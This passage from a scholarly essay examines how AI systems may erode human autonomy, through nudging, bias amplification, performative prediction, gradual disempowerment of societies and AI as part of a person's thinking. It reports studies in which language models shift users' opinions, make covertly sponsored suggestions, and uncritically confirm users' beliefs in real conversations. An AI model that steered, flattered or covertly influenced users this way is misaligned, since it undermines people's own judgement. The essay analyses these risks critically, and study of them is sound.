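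His argument concerns societies as well as individuals. People find out what is worth doing partly by trying different things and learning from one another's mistakes. If one widely used assistant persuaded nearly every unhappy accountant to stay in the profession, hardly anyone would find out how leaving turns out, and the advice could remain wrong without anybody noticing.

Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of nudging with the economist Richard Thaler, answers general objections to nudges by arguing that they are inevitable. An employer has to enrol people by default, leave them out by default, or force them to choose, and even a forced choice may favour whichever option comes first. Koralus accepts that some choices must have a default, but denies that somebody must therefore design the choice to steer people. The streets of many old towns developed gradually as residents dealt with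 one constraint after another, and it would be odd to call that urban planning.

The weak evidence for nudges is a problem for Koralus as well as for Sunstein. Koralus notes that researchers have to work hard to find framing effects, that some of these effects shrink as people gain experience, and that one group found no evidence for nudging once it had corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. If framing has little effect on people, AI-driven framing may have little effect too. He could answer that software can look for the rare frame that works on a particular person and use it repeatedly. If each frame changed a choice 1 per cent of the time (an invented figure), 200 framed choices a year would change two decisions on average, which would matter if one of them concerned a career.

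Koralus wants designers to build assistants that ask questions, as Socrates did, instead of steering people to an answer. The accountant's assistant might have asked what would have to change at work for her to stay. This would probably have helped her more than a drafted letter. But questions also direct attention, and six weeks of questions about her manager could have deepened the quarrel.

### Bias that passes from people to software and back

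In experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested whether software can amplify a bias it learned from people and then pass it on to others. In one experiment, 50 people briefly saw groups of twelve faces and judged whether each group was, on average, more happy or more sad. They answered "more sad" about 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer about 65 per cent of the time.

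Nobody designed the network to exaggerate people's bias. If people call an ambiguous group of faces sad slightly more often than happy, a network that always answers "sad" will match them more often than one that answers "sad" only as often as they do. Training a network to agree with people can therefore turn a slight bias into a strong one.

New participants then judged faces alone and showed no bias. Next they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They switched on about a third of the trials where the network disagreed, and over the session their share of "more sad" answers rose to about 56 per cent. The effect was significantly smaller when people exchanged answers with other people. In another experiment, participants chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. After they saw pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which mostly shows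 white men in that job, the share who picked a white man rose from about 32 to about 38 per cent.

These shifts of about six percentage points came from short exposure, and participants often did not realize how much the software had influenced them. That matters for Christman's test, because people cannot reconsider an influence they do not know about. But people's judgements improved when Glickman and Sharot gave them an accurate algorithm in a task about moving dots.

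The face experiment ran the circuit only once, from people to network to other people. Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into large ones, but that would require further rounds in which new networks learn from the influenced participants. Outside a laboratory, people can also find out that they misjudged a face, for example when someone they thought was sad smiles. The accountant had less chance of correction, because there was no fact about how unhappy she ought to have been that could show that she and the assistant had overshot. The experiments all come from one research group, so an independent replication with several rounds and a long gap before the last measurement would be very useful.

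### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can also affect events by changing how people act. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money.

In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and three colleagues gave such cases a mathematical form, which they called performative prediction. Let θ stand for a model's internal values, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that arises once people use that model. In ordinary machine learning, the data stay the same whichever model the engineers choose. Here the choice of θ changes them. A model θ* is performatively stable if

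θ* = argmin over θ of E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*).

θ* makes the smallest average error of any model on the data that its own use produces. Engineers who retrain it on fresh data will get the same model back, so they have no reason to change it.

Suppose the accountant's firm predicts what percentage of a department will leave each year. If managers ignored the prediction, 10 per cent would leave. But they respond to a high prediction by withholding training and long projects, so the percentage who actually leave is

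10 + 0.5 × prediction.

The firm starts by predicting that 10 per cent will leave, and 15 per cent do. It retrains the software, which predicts 15, and 17.5 per cent leave. With further retraining, both figures settle at 20 per cent, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The prediction is then accurate, but half of the people who leave do so because of how managers reacted to it.

Another firm treats its staff worse, and 30 per cent would leave if managers ignored the software. Its managers respond to a high prediction by raising pay, so the percentage who leave is 30 − 0.5 × prediction. Departures here also settle at 20 per cent. Both firms have the same software and the same perfect record, but the predictions have increased departures in the first firm and reduced them in the second. Checking accuracy cannot reveal this difference, but hiding the predictions from managers in some randomly chosen departments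 would, because departures there would be 10 per cent in the first firm and 30 per cent in the second.

A stable point may not exist. If managers in the first firm reacted so harshly that the percentage was 10 + 1.2 × prediction, each retraining would raise the figure until the whole department had gone. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the model's effect on the data is weak enough and the measure of error is smooth and curved enough. They also distinguished a stable model from the one with the lowest error once its own effect on the data is counted. The second may achieve its low error by making people more predictable, and neither is necessarily good for the people it describes.

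This makes precise the claim that autonomy can shrink without anybody intending it. In the first firm, nobody would rather have 20 per cent of employees leave than 10 per cent. The people who leave because of the prediction have fewer good options at work than they would have had without it, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the software.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from a firm to whole societies. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through small improvements in AI, without any system seizing power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies such a loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents and no single defining event.

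Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states mostly give people something like what they want for two reasons. People have some deliberate control over these systems, through voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because many people earn a living by growing, shipping and making it, and because the buyer has earned the money to pay for it.

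If AI systems did most of the work more cheaply, both supports would weaken. Strikes would have little force, and consumers would have less to spend because most of them live on wages. The accountant's employer, for example, has to take her letter of resignation seriously because it needs someone to do the accounts. If software did them, she could still resign, but threatening to do so would give her no leverage. In Prunkl's terms, her authenticity might be intact but her agency much reduced.

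Kulveit and colleagues apply the same analysis to culture. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, and communities ruined by such ideas tended to die out or lose to others. AI systems that write, select and spread ideas would remove this limit. One early example is "Sydney", the erratic persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models, some of which can now adopt a similar manner after a few lines of prompting. States have depended on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and have had to offer schooling and rights in return. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to offer them.

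Where markets or states already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those outcomes more effectively than human workers, who sometimes refuse. Failures also spread from the economy to law and public opinion, because companies that gain by replacing people can use their profits to influence the laws and opinions that might otherwise have restrained them. The last step is disempowerment, in which people can no longer command resources or influence events. It might be relative, with people growing richer while their share of decisions shrinks, or absolute, with people unable to afford land, energy and food.

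In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a similar process, which he called robust and agent-agnostic. It is agent-agnostic because its outcome does not depend on which people or machines carry it out, and robust because others fill the gap when one participant drops out. In his main story, competing companies adopt software that recommends business decisions. The companies that follow it most closely outgrow the rest, and their suppliers and customers automate in turn, until most trade takes place among automated firms. Boards can no longer follow what their firms do, and regulators cannot keep up. The firms gradually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch also told a version in which different jobs are automated first, and it ended the same way.

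This could happen without anyone choosing it. Suppose that firms with human managers grow by 2 per cent a year, firms run by software grow by 6 per cent, and the software-run firms start with a tenth of the market. After 58 years, the software-run firms would have more than half the market, though no firm had changed its policy. If a regulator closed one of ten equally large software-run firms at the start, and the remaining firms of both kinds shared its customers in proportion to their size, this would delay the halfway point by less than three years. A rule that removed the difference in growth among all firms would stop the shift. The growth rates are invented, and a smaller gap would make the process much slower, but the contrast between the two remedies does not depend on them.

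The obvious objection to Critch is that owners do not want to starve, so if every firm's software served its owners, it would warn them and help them stop. A defender can reply that any owner who held back alone would lose the market to the others, so loyal software is not enough without an agreement that binds everybody. But software good enough to run a company might also be good at negotiating and monitoring such agreements. Much therefore depends on whether AI improves cooperation as fast as it intensifies competition, and neither side has evidence about that.

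Jedlička objects more broadly that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh are technologically deterministic. In both, he argues, feedback loops only ever reinforce the danger, and people slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict or organized resistance. He cites a history of war and technology in which Roland compares an invention to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. He expects counter-movements, divergence between countries and hostile reactions to AI, so a trend might branch or reverse. The expectation of very powerful AI might even cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a social singularity.

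This criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that economic pressure would erode the political and cultural means of resisting. They also describe checks on harmful change, such as the fate of self-destructive communities, and explain why AI might remove those checks. The image of the open door is also less reassuring in a competitive market, where firms may have to follow once a rival has gone through.

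But Jedlička is right that they treat resistance mainly as something that economic pressure wears down. They do not estimate how strong resistance might be or when it would come too late. His alternative does not include these estimates either. It lists mechanisms that might redirect the process but does not indicate which would prevail.

### How experts rank the loss of agency

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings, read one another's anonymous reasons and then revise their ratings. One of the risks, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers handing key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions that reduce people's control. As a result, people may feel disempowered or lose the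 ability to shape a fulfilling life.

The experts did not rank this risk among the five most severe, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. Nor was it among the five they most often chose as one of their three greatest concerns. The fifth risk on that list was chosen by 21.6 per cent of experts, so at most that share chose this one. The experts estimated a 5 to 10 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took pragmatic measures. Catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, losses above 100 billion dollars, or damage of comparable gravity to rights or democracy.

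These judgements are weak evidence against the theories of undirected loss, because the survey was poorly suited to measuring such losses. Its severity scale covered ten kinds of harm but not autonomy, though human rights and democratic norms come close. Five years is a short time for a gradual process, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster than a slow social change. The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

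The categories also divide up what *Gradual Disempowerment* treats as one process. Competitive dynamics and power centralization, which are central to that process, both ranked in the top five for severity, and power centralization was the second most common concern. When Saeri and colleagues discuss why power centralization might persist despite safeguards, they cite Kulveit and colleagues. One expert who chose loss of agency among the top three concerns expected it to result from millions of interacting AI agents producing patterns that nobody intended, in a system that people depended on too much to switch off. So experts may rank loss of agency low as a separate hazard and still take seriously the process that could lead to it.

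### What would count against these accounts

Theories about a process that nobody directs are easy to defend against contrary evidence, but a theory that fits both prosperity and decline gives no reason to expect either. Falling wages seem to support *Gradual Disempowerment*, but rising wages fit it too, because its simplified model has wages rising before they collapse. If human culture flourishes, that may be relative disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues compare to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever while their influence remains small. If people feel free, they may not have noticed how algorithms arrange their choices.

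Publishing a warning about gradual disempowerment can affect whether it comes true. If the warning frightens voters into protecting human jobs and disempowerment does not happen, its supporters can claim that it worked. But if it persuades people that resistance is hopeless, it may help to bring disempowerment about.

The individual model can also be made to fit any outcome if someone attributes a hidden goal to a system whatever it does. The causal test limited this because it depended on how the system would respond to a change. People who use distributed accounts need to make similar predictions before they see the results.

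| Account | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Deleuze's dividual | Organizations with detailed data about people still decide most important cases by hearing the person |
| Algorithmic governmentality | Profiles change what people do only when people know about them and accept them |
| Hypernudge | Framing that software keeps adjusting moves choices no more than one fixed default |
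| Koralus on nudging at scale | Long-term users of AI advisers choose as variously as other people, and stand by their choices after learning how the adviser framed them |
| Feedback between people and AI | Later rounds add no bias, or the bias fades once people see real outcomes |
| Performative prediction in a given case | Outcomes stay the same where nobody sees the prediction |
| Gradual disempowerment | Over decades, institutions that need people's labour least serve them as well as the others do |
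| Robust agent-agnostic process | Stopping one firm or system ends the harm, and no rival takes its place |

Most of the observations in the table could be made through an experiment or an ordinary study. Gradual disempowerment is the hardest to test, because people who hold this theory expect the worst harm after institutions have stopped needing people, when it might be too late to act on the evidence. Governments funded mainly by oil instead of taxes offer a partial substitute, and political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil money makes rulers less answerable to citizens. But even these governments still need soldiers and officials, so we can't learn from them what would happen if a government needed nobody.

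A weaker version is easier to check in the meantime. If dependence on people keeps institutions responsive, a company that automates its customer service and back office should become slower to act on complaints from staff and customers than similar companies that have not. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after the change, provided they decide in advance what to measure and how large a difference would matter. Finding no difference would not refute the theory for whole states, but it would remove some of the support the theory gets from everyday experience.

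The easiest test would be for the accountant's firm to hide the scores from managers in a randomly chosen half of its departments for a year. If people in those departments left as often as people elsewhere, the scores would not explain the departures, and it would make more sense to look at the pay, the workload or the manager.

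## When an AI system becomes part of a person's own thinking

A manipulative adviser and a hidden score both influence the accountant from outside. But many philosophers and cognitive scientists doubt that a person's thinking happens only inside the body, and an AI system that she consulted all day might be part of her own thinking. It would then be unclear what it could mean for the system to interfere with her.

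### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument that a person's mind can extend beyond the head. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook and writes down whatever he learns. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in the notebook and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. By their parity principle, a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head is still thinking when part of it happens outside it.

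Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at it easily, and automatically accepts what he finds there. They did not think every useful object is part of someone's mind. They also considered requiring that he had consciously endorsed the information in the past, but were unsure about this, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing.

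By the sixth week, the accountant's assistant arguably met the first three conditions. The fourth is more difficult because the assistant composes replies she has never seen before, whereas Otto put the address in his notebook himself. The assistant's record of her savings is like one of Otto's entries, but its opinion of her manager is not. The same product could serve as part of her memory and, a minute later, supply a claim that is new to her.

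Critics of the extended mind object that a notebook works very differently from a memory, and that using an object constantly does not make it part of one's thinking. They usually call thinking "embedded" instead, meaning that it depends heavily on tools but does not include them. Later defenders replied that tools are valuable because they do what brains do badly, as pen and paper do in long division. Sprevak (2019), in *Extended Cognition*, notes that the extended mind claim covers only the information-processing side of mental life, although it has inspired similar claims about emotions, agency and the self. Someone can therefore accept that the accountant's memory extends to the assistant without accepting that her self does.

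Clark applied the idea to chatbots in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains, tools and one another, and have worried about it since at least Plato, who has Socrates tell of a king who feared that writing would weaken memory. Clark points out that a new tool can also broaden the ideas people consider. Human Go players, for example, made more original moves after programs began to beat the best of them. He accepts that some reliance can be harmful, and wants people to learn which outputs to trust and when. This is easier for Go players, because every game ends in a win or a loss, than for the accountant, who will never find out how staying at the firm would have gone.

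### Pilots, drivers and companies

Otto's case still has a person at its centre, but in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins attributes the thinking to a whole cockpit. As an airliner slows down to land, its crew extends panels on the wings to keep it in the air. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. The pilots work out the weight, pick the card that lists the speeds for it, and move small markers around the rim of the airspeed dial to match. Later, when they are busy, they can compare the needle with the next marker instead of recalling a number, and one pilot checks the other aloud.

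Hutchins treats the markers as part of the cockpit's memory system, more than as an aid to either pilot's memory. On this view, a study of one pilot's brain would miss most of the process. This approach, known as distributed cognition, resembles Latour's account of the door in spreading a task over people and things, but Hutchins specifically traces how information changes form as it passes from a table to a card to a dial.

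The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles extends the idea to larger and looser systems, which she calls cognitive assemblages. In *Unthought* (2017) she defines cognition as a process that interprets information in contexts that connect it with meaning. This definition includes plants and computers as well as people, but excludes avalanches, which cannot make choices. One of her examples is the Los Angeles traffic control system, in which sensors under the roads send data to software that adjusts the signals, and human operators step in when something unusual happens. Drivers respond to the signals, and the sensors record their responses.

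Both descriptions are accurate, and both come from settings where the participants want much the same thing. The two pilots want to land safely, and most drivers want to get home. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, cites several critics who think theories of extended thinking rely too much on such cases. Aagaard calls this a dogma of harmony, and points to people who keep picking up their phones against their better judgement. Slaby describes "mind invasion", in which a workplace or a technology gradually shapes people's feelings and habits to suit an institution. Haraldsen argues that older aids, such as memory techniques, generally served their users' goals, while many digital products also serve the commercial goals of the firms that run them.

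These criticisms show that a thing could be part of how the accountant thinks and still partly serve someone else's interests, which a notebook cannot do. They do not show that her assistant is outside her mind.

### The dilemma

Suppose the accountant relies on the assistant as Otto relies on his notebook, and its replies gradually persuade her to leave her job. If the assistant is part of her mind, one part of her has influenced another, as when remembering a bad day discourages her, and nobody would call that interference. If the assistant is not part of her mind, something foreign has been constantly shaping her thoughts. But the same is true of anyone who depends on a diary, a calculator or a sensible friend, so ordinary reliance begins to look like intrusion.

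Both halves of the dilemma assume that an influence counts as interference because of where it comes from. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is a counterexample, since his craving is inside him and he still disowns it. Conversely, most people learned their native language from others and do not regard it as an imposition. Whether the assistant is inside or outside the accountant therefore doesn't settle whether its influence undermined her autonomy.

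The boundary still affects how serious some kinds of interference are. Suppose a stranger rewrites the address in Otto's notebook while Otto sleeps. If the notebook is part of Otto's memory, the stranger has tampered with his mind, not just damaged his property and misled him. Clark and Chalmers noted that interfering with a person's surroundings might sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. J. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos later argued that deliberately damaging a device of this kind could amount to personal assault. Most people would hesitate to call damaging a notebook assault, but they might not hesitate over the device attached to the skull of Neil Harbisson, an artist who sees no colours and uses it to hear them.

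A company that altered the assistant overnight to favour certain careers would be in the stranger's position. It could not argue in its defence that the influence came from within the accountant's extended mind, because the company would have put that influence there. Incorporating the assistant makes her more vulnerable to the company, because she can incorporate it only if she accepts what it gives her without checking.

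A common compromise is that she should knowingly decide to rely on the assistant at the start and check its reliability from time to time. This works for a notebook, which changes only when its owner writes in it. But the company can update the assistant after she checks it, and the old check is then little evidence that the new version is reliable, so she would also need to hear about changes.

The dilemma is harder to escape when nobody alters anything. Suppose her complaints and the assistant's sympathetic replies reinforced each other. If the assistant is part of her, she was brooding, and people who brood do not usually count as victims of interference, though they may be thinking badly. The problem would then be her competence to govern herself, and the remedy would be to notice the habit and break it. If the assistant is a separate party, it was more like a friend who agrees too readily,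 and she could ask the company to change it or seek other opinions. In practice she can do all of these things without first deciding whether the assistant is part of her mind.

### What extends, and what stays with the person

One response is that a person's mind can extend into a tool while the agent is still only the person. Otto's memory may include the notebook, but Otto is the one who walks to the museum, and if he stole a painting there, only he would be punished. Chalmers has argued that consciousness does not extend, because information in a notebook must pass through the eyes and visual system before the brain can use it to control behaviour. If being an agent requires experiencing one's actions as one's own, only Otto is an agent.

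Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, shows how much this verdict depends on the definition of agency. If agents must have intentions and reasons, as the philosopher Donald Davidson held, then when a person uses a device, only the person is an agent. But she argues that the two can together form an agent under the 2009 account by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. The person, she grants, still supplies the motive and the initiative. However, the processes that carry out the task are spread across both, and their definition does not depend on exactly where control is located.

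If the person supplies everything that makes the larger system an agent, what does the larger agent add? Tomczyk replies that the choice of system depends partly on the observer's purpose. If a cat moves her kitten closer to keep it warm, the kitten has not acted, but for an observer who treats the family as one system, the source of the movement is inside that system. Likewise, a woman using a program usually thinks of it as separate from herself, while someone explaining how the task got done may prefer to treat the two as one system.

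The 2009 account requires a system's norms to come from within it, which also suggests a test that she does not make explicit. If the company had told the assistant to steer unhappy workers towards its own recruitment site, some of the pair's norms would have come from outside, and the accountant and the assistant would no longer be one agent in this sense, however smoothly they worked together.

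In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) start from what a person can do with and without a device. On the account they use, a moral agent can choose freely, can work out what she ought to do in the light of moral reasons, and has the motivation and ability to act on that judgment. They imagine six people who each start to use an AI-based device.

| User | Device | Effect |
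|---|---|---|
| Mari, whose emotions overwhelm her decisions | A shirt that improves impulse control | She can make free choices in emotional situations |
| Riku, who cannot read other people's emotions | A helmet that detects them in faces and voices | He can take people's feelings into account |
| Lisa, who is too depressed to act on her decisions | A pump that releases mood-lifting chemicals at the right moment | She can do what she has decided to do |
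| Reko, who is overloaded | An assistant that plans his days and drafts his messages | He stops making his own choices |
| Jari, who wants a better memory | A memory enhancer that sometimes invents events | He reasons from things that never happened |
| Sari, who is tired of making moral effort | A "moral enhancer" that tells her what is right | She no longer feels that her good deeds are hers |

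Telakivi and colleagues note that it seems natural to count Riku's helmet as part of the agent he has become, but to see Reko as an agent whom his assistant is suppressing. They explain the difference by separating two questions. Whether a device is part of someone's thinking depends on how the thinking works, while whether it is part of the agent depends on whether it contributes to the capacities that make the person an agent.

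This avoids the dilemma, because the assistant's influence on Reko remains a threat even if it is fully part of his thinking. But we can apply the rule to a device only after we know how it affected a person. Reko could not have used it to foresee the threat when he installed the planner, which helped him at first. A device may also do both things at once, as Telakivi and colleagues acknowledge. Reko's planner could give him time for his children while taking over his decisions.

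The helpful devices also carry a risk, because Mari can act freely in emotional situations only while the shirt works. If its maker went out of business or raised the price beyond what she could afford, she would lose that ability even though nobody had interfered with her choices. Reko could probably recover by deleting his app, although Telakivi and colleagues warn that unused abilities may fade.

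### Words that arrive halfway

The accountant exchanged whole messages with her assistant, so she could read each reply and decide what to make of it. Software that finishes a person's sentences intervenes while she is still writing. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros compare this with ordinary writing, which they say involves two loops. In one, the words a writer puts down suggest further words. In the other, she rereads and edits, sometimes finding that a sentence is not what she meant. The writer used to carry out both loops herself. A language model can now take part in either, and its words can seem to be hers although she did not write them. Barandiaran and Almendros call this form of agency "midtended", because it falls between what a person intends and what a tool extends.

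*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) develops the idea into a definition. Midtention takes place when a system's contributions become a constitutive part of how a person intentionally makes something, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. In the paper's example, someone at a conference says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but cannot find the word to criticize his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it as expressing his own opinion.

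They measure such cases along two dimensions. Depth is how finely the person's and the system's contributions interlock, ranging from finished works to paragraphs, single words, movements and perhaps one day brain signals. Width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written. An ordinary chat is shallow, so the accountant's six weeks were closer to conversation than to midtention. If she had typed her resignation letter with software completing each phrase, that would have been midtention.

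Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo do not consider the software a conversation partner, because they hold that it has no purposes of its own and that people cannot negotiate with it as they can with one another. They also reject the comparison with a potter's clay, which resists and guides the potter's hands but does not predict what the potter will make. The software does predict what its user will make, based on the user's earlier work and other people's.

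In one example, a diner wears smart glasses connected to an AI system. She is ordering fish on a hot day and starts to ask for "a fresh white wine, like..." when a voice in her ear supplies a brand. She has liked this wine before and might have chosen it if she had noticed it on the list. Two other wines would have suited her equally well, but the maker of this one had paid for the suggestion.

Suppose 900 such diners would each be happy with any of the three wines and, without the suggestion, would divide evenly among them. If the voice persuades half of those who would have picked another wine, the sponsor sells 600 bottles instead of 300. All 600 buyers can truthfully say that they like the wine and could have chosen it themselves. Many would probably not mind learning about the payment, so their choices would pass Christman's test. The test would reveal little about the company's influence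 on 300 of the choices, because the suggestion came before the diners had a settled wish for it to override.

The last clause of the definition is weak because a person's sense of authorship is poor evidence of how much she contributed. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that this sense does not guarantee an authentic product, and add that people may adopt a suggestion from laziness or from fear that their own work would be worse. The software's close fit to her does not help much either. Otto shaped his own notebook, but a company does most of the fitting of the software and can fit it to its own aims at the same time.

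*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler et al., 2024) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people did not consider themselves the owners of text that an AI system had generated for them, yet tended not to name the system as an author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. Participants would put their names to text they did not feel they had written, and the definition does not specify which of these matters.

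Noller goes furthest in treating the person and the system together. He holds that AI helps to constitute human agency, rather than affecting it from outside, by changing which actions seem possible, desirable or appropriate. He does not attribute autonomy to machines. Instead, he would assess the human–AI ensemble by whether the coupling between them is sound, which depends on factors such as how intelligible the system is and what data it was trained on.

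This fits the accountant's cycle of complaint and sympathy better than any account that starts with a single party, but it is less helpful when she wants to object. Noller writes that patterns of interaction can sustain, extend or distort human agency, but to recognize distortion we need some idea of what her agency was like, or could be like, without it. Telakivi and colleagues offer one in their list of capacities. It seems best to use that list as the standard and look for losses of those capacities at the fine scale Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe, where a person accepts a suggested word before she has decided what to say.

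### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Experiments can directly study how a person thinks with an AI system. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from a language model that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts. People who wrote with the model leaned towards its side in their posts, and a survey afterwards found that their stated opinions had shifted the same way.

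The model in that experiment is now several generations old. Participants were surveyed straight after writing, so the result doesn't show how long such shifts last. It also doesn't show whether the writing mattered, because participants had read a series of one-sided suggestions, and reading them may have been enough to cause the shift.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes moved towards the position built into the suggestions they saw while writing, and the shift was larger than when people read similar content as fixed text. Most participants did not notice the bias or its influence on them, and warning them about it before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

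This fits a psychological finding from the 1950s. Irving Janis and Bert King found that people who had to improvise a speech for a position tended to move towards it more than people who only listened to one. People seem to be persuaded partly by hearing themselves argue. An assistant that suggests the next phrase may draw on the same tendency, influencing writers through their own activity. Such influence is hard to classify as either internal or external, but the experimenters could still trace it to the suggestions because they changed nothing else.

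When an AI system is part of a person's thinking, the most useful way to judge its influence is to compare the person's opinions with those they would have held without it. A writer who uses such a system cannot tell by introspection which of her opinions she would have held anyway, nor can her readers. But the company that makes the system, or a regulator with access to it, could randomly vary its suggestions and measure whether people's views diverge. It would need to repeat the measurement months later, since an effect that fades within days is a much smaller threat than one that becomes part of how someone thinks.

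### When the next step is already there

Besides opinions, such software can affect people's subjectivity, meaning how they come to see and describe themselves. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without suggestions from an AI system. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. In one typical failure, the system suggested American celebrities to someone starting to type an Indian film star's name.

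The writers could reject each suggestion, and no single suggestion harmed them. But people work out who they are partly by telling others about themselves, and the software offered many writers the same outside view of their own lives. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo make a similar point using the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's idea that people form an identity by narrating it. If part of the narration happens without their noticing, they lose some control over the identity that results. The study measured only writing, in a single session, so any effect on identity remains a conjecture.

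Some neuroscientists think that the brain constantly predicts the effects of its own actions. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that a good autocomplete system delivers such predictions from outside, just before the person would have made them, and they are tempted to call this a short circuit of agency. Their claim depends on a contested theory of the brain, but a similar problem arises even if that theory is wrong. A person offered a ready-made next step, such as a sentence, a reply to a friend or a plan for Saturday, only has to accept or refuse it.

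Frankfurt and Christman explain autonomy in terms of whether people endorse their desires, and say little about who initiates them. Someone could accept and sincerely endorse a hundred suggestions a day without initiating anything herself. This may not matter when she is choosing wine or the greeting in an e-mail, but it would matter if she no longer knew what to do on an evening without suggestions. The accountant valued her old wish to teach partly because it had occurred to her unprompted, long before the six weeks.

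AI may also make it harder for people to keep to their plans. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo point out that people rely on earlier intentions to keep their lives steady, as friends do when they meet every Wednesday. Instant messaging led many friends to renegotiate such plans every week, and software that keeps proposing better arrangements could lead people to do the same with larger commitments.

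They also think the writer can use the software to her advantage by treating its suggestion as a prediction of what someone like her would say next, and then saying something else. This would suit a confident novelist better than a tired employee answering messages late at night. A simpler way to keep the initiative would be to write the first sentence before turning suggestions on, and a software company could make that the default.

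### Handing over judgement in real conversations

Laboratory studies cannot show how often people hand over their judgement in daily life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. A language model classified the conversations so the researchers did not have to read private exchanges.

Researchers have looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort somebody's picture of reality, lead them to value judgements that are not really theirs, or lead them to act against their own values. If a woman asks Claude whether her partner is manipulating her, Claude might confirm it without question, tell her that protecting herself matters more than talking to him, and write a message for her to send unchanged. These responses would illustrate the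 three risks in turn.

| Potential for | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted judgements of value | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions out of line with the person's values | About 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each category. The rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health than when they asked for help with software. These users typically asked, without being steered, what to do, whether they were in the wrong, or for a message to send, and accepted the answer with little resistance.

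A person's risk depends on how many conversations she has, as well as on the rate per conversation. If the accountant had thirty conversations, each with an independent 1 in 1,300 chance of severely distorting her beliefs, her chance of at least one would be about 2.3 per cent. Her topics were personal, which would raise the figure, but if a small number of people account for most of the severe cases, it would be lower for everybody else. The method also classifies each conversation separately, so it would have recorded thirty mildly one-sided evenings as no worse than thirty mild cases, even though together they might have changed her more than a single severe one.

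The study also measured only the potential for harm and, in most cases, could not establish whether anybody was harmed. A model made the judgements, and some of them, such as what a stranger's real values are, would be difficult for a human reader. The conversations all came from Claude, and its developer, Anthropic, took part in the research. The researchers found that such cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, but this comparison used conversations that users had chosen to rate, and the researchers could not identify the cause. Claude's users and the subjects they discussed may have changed.

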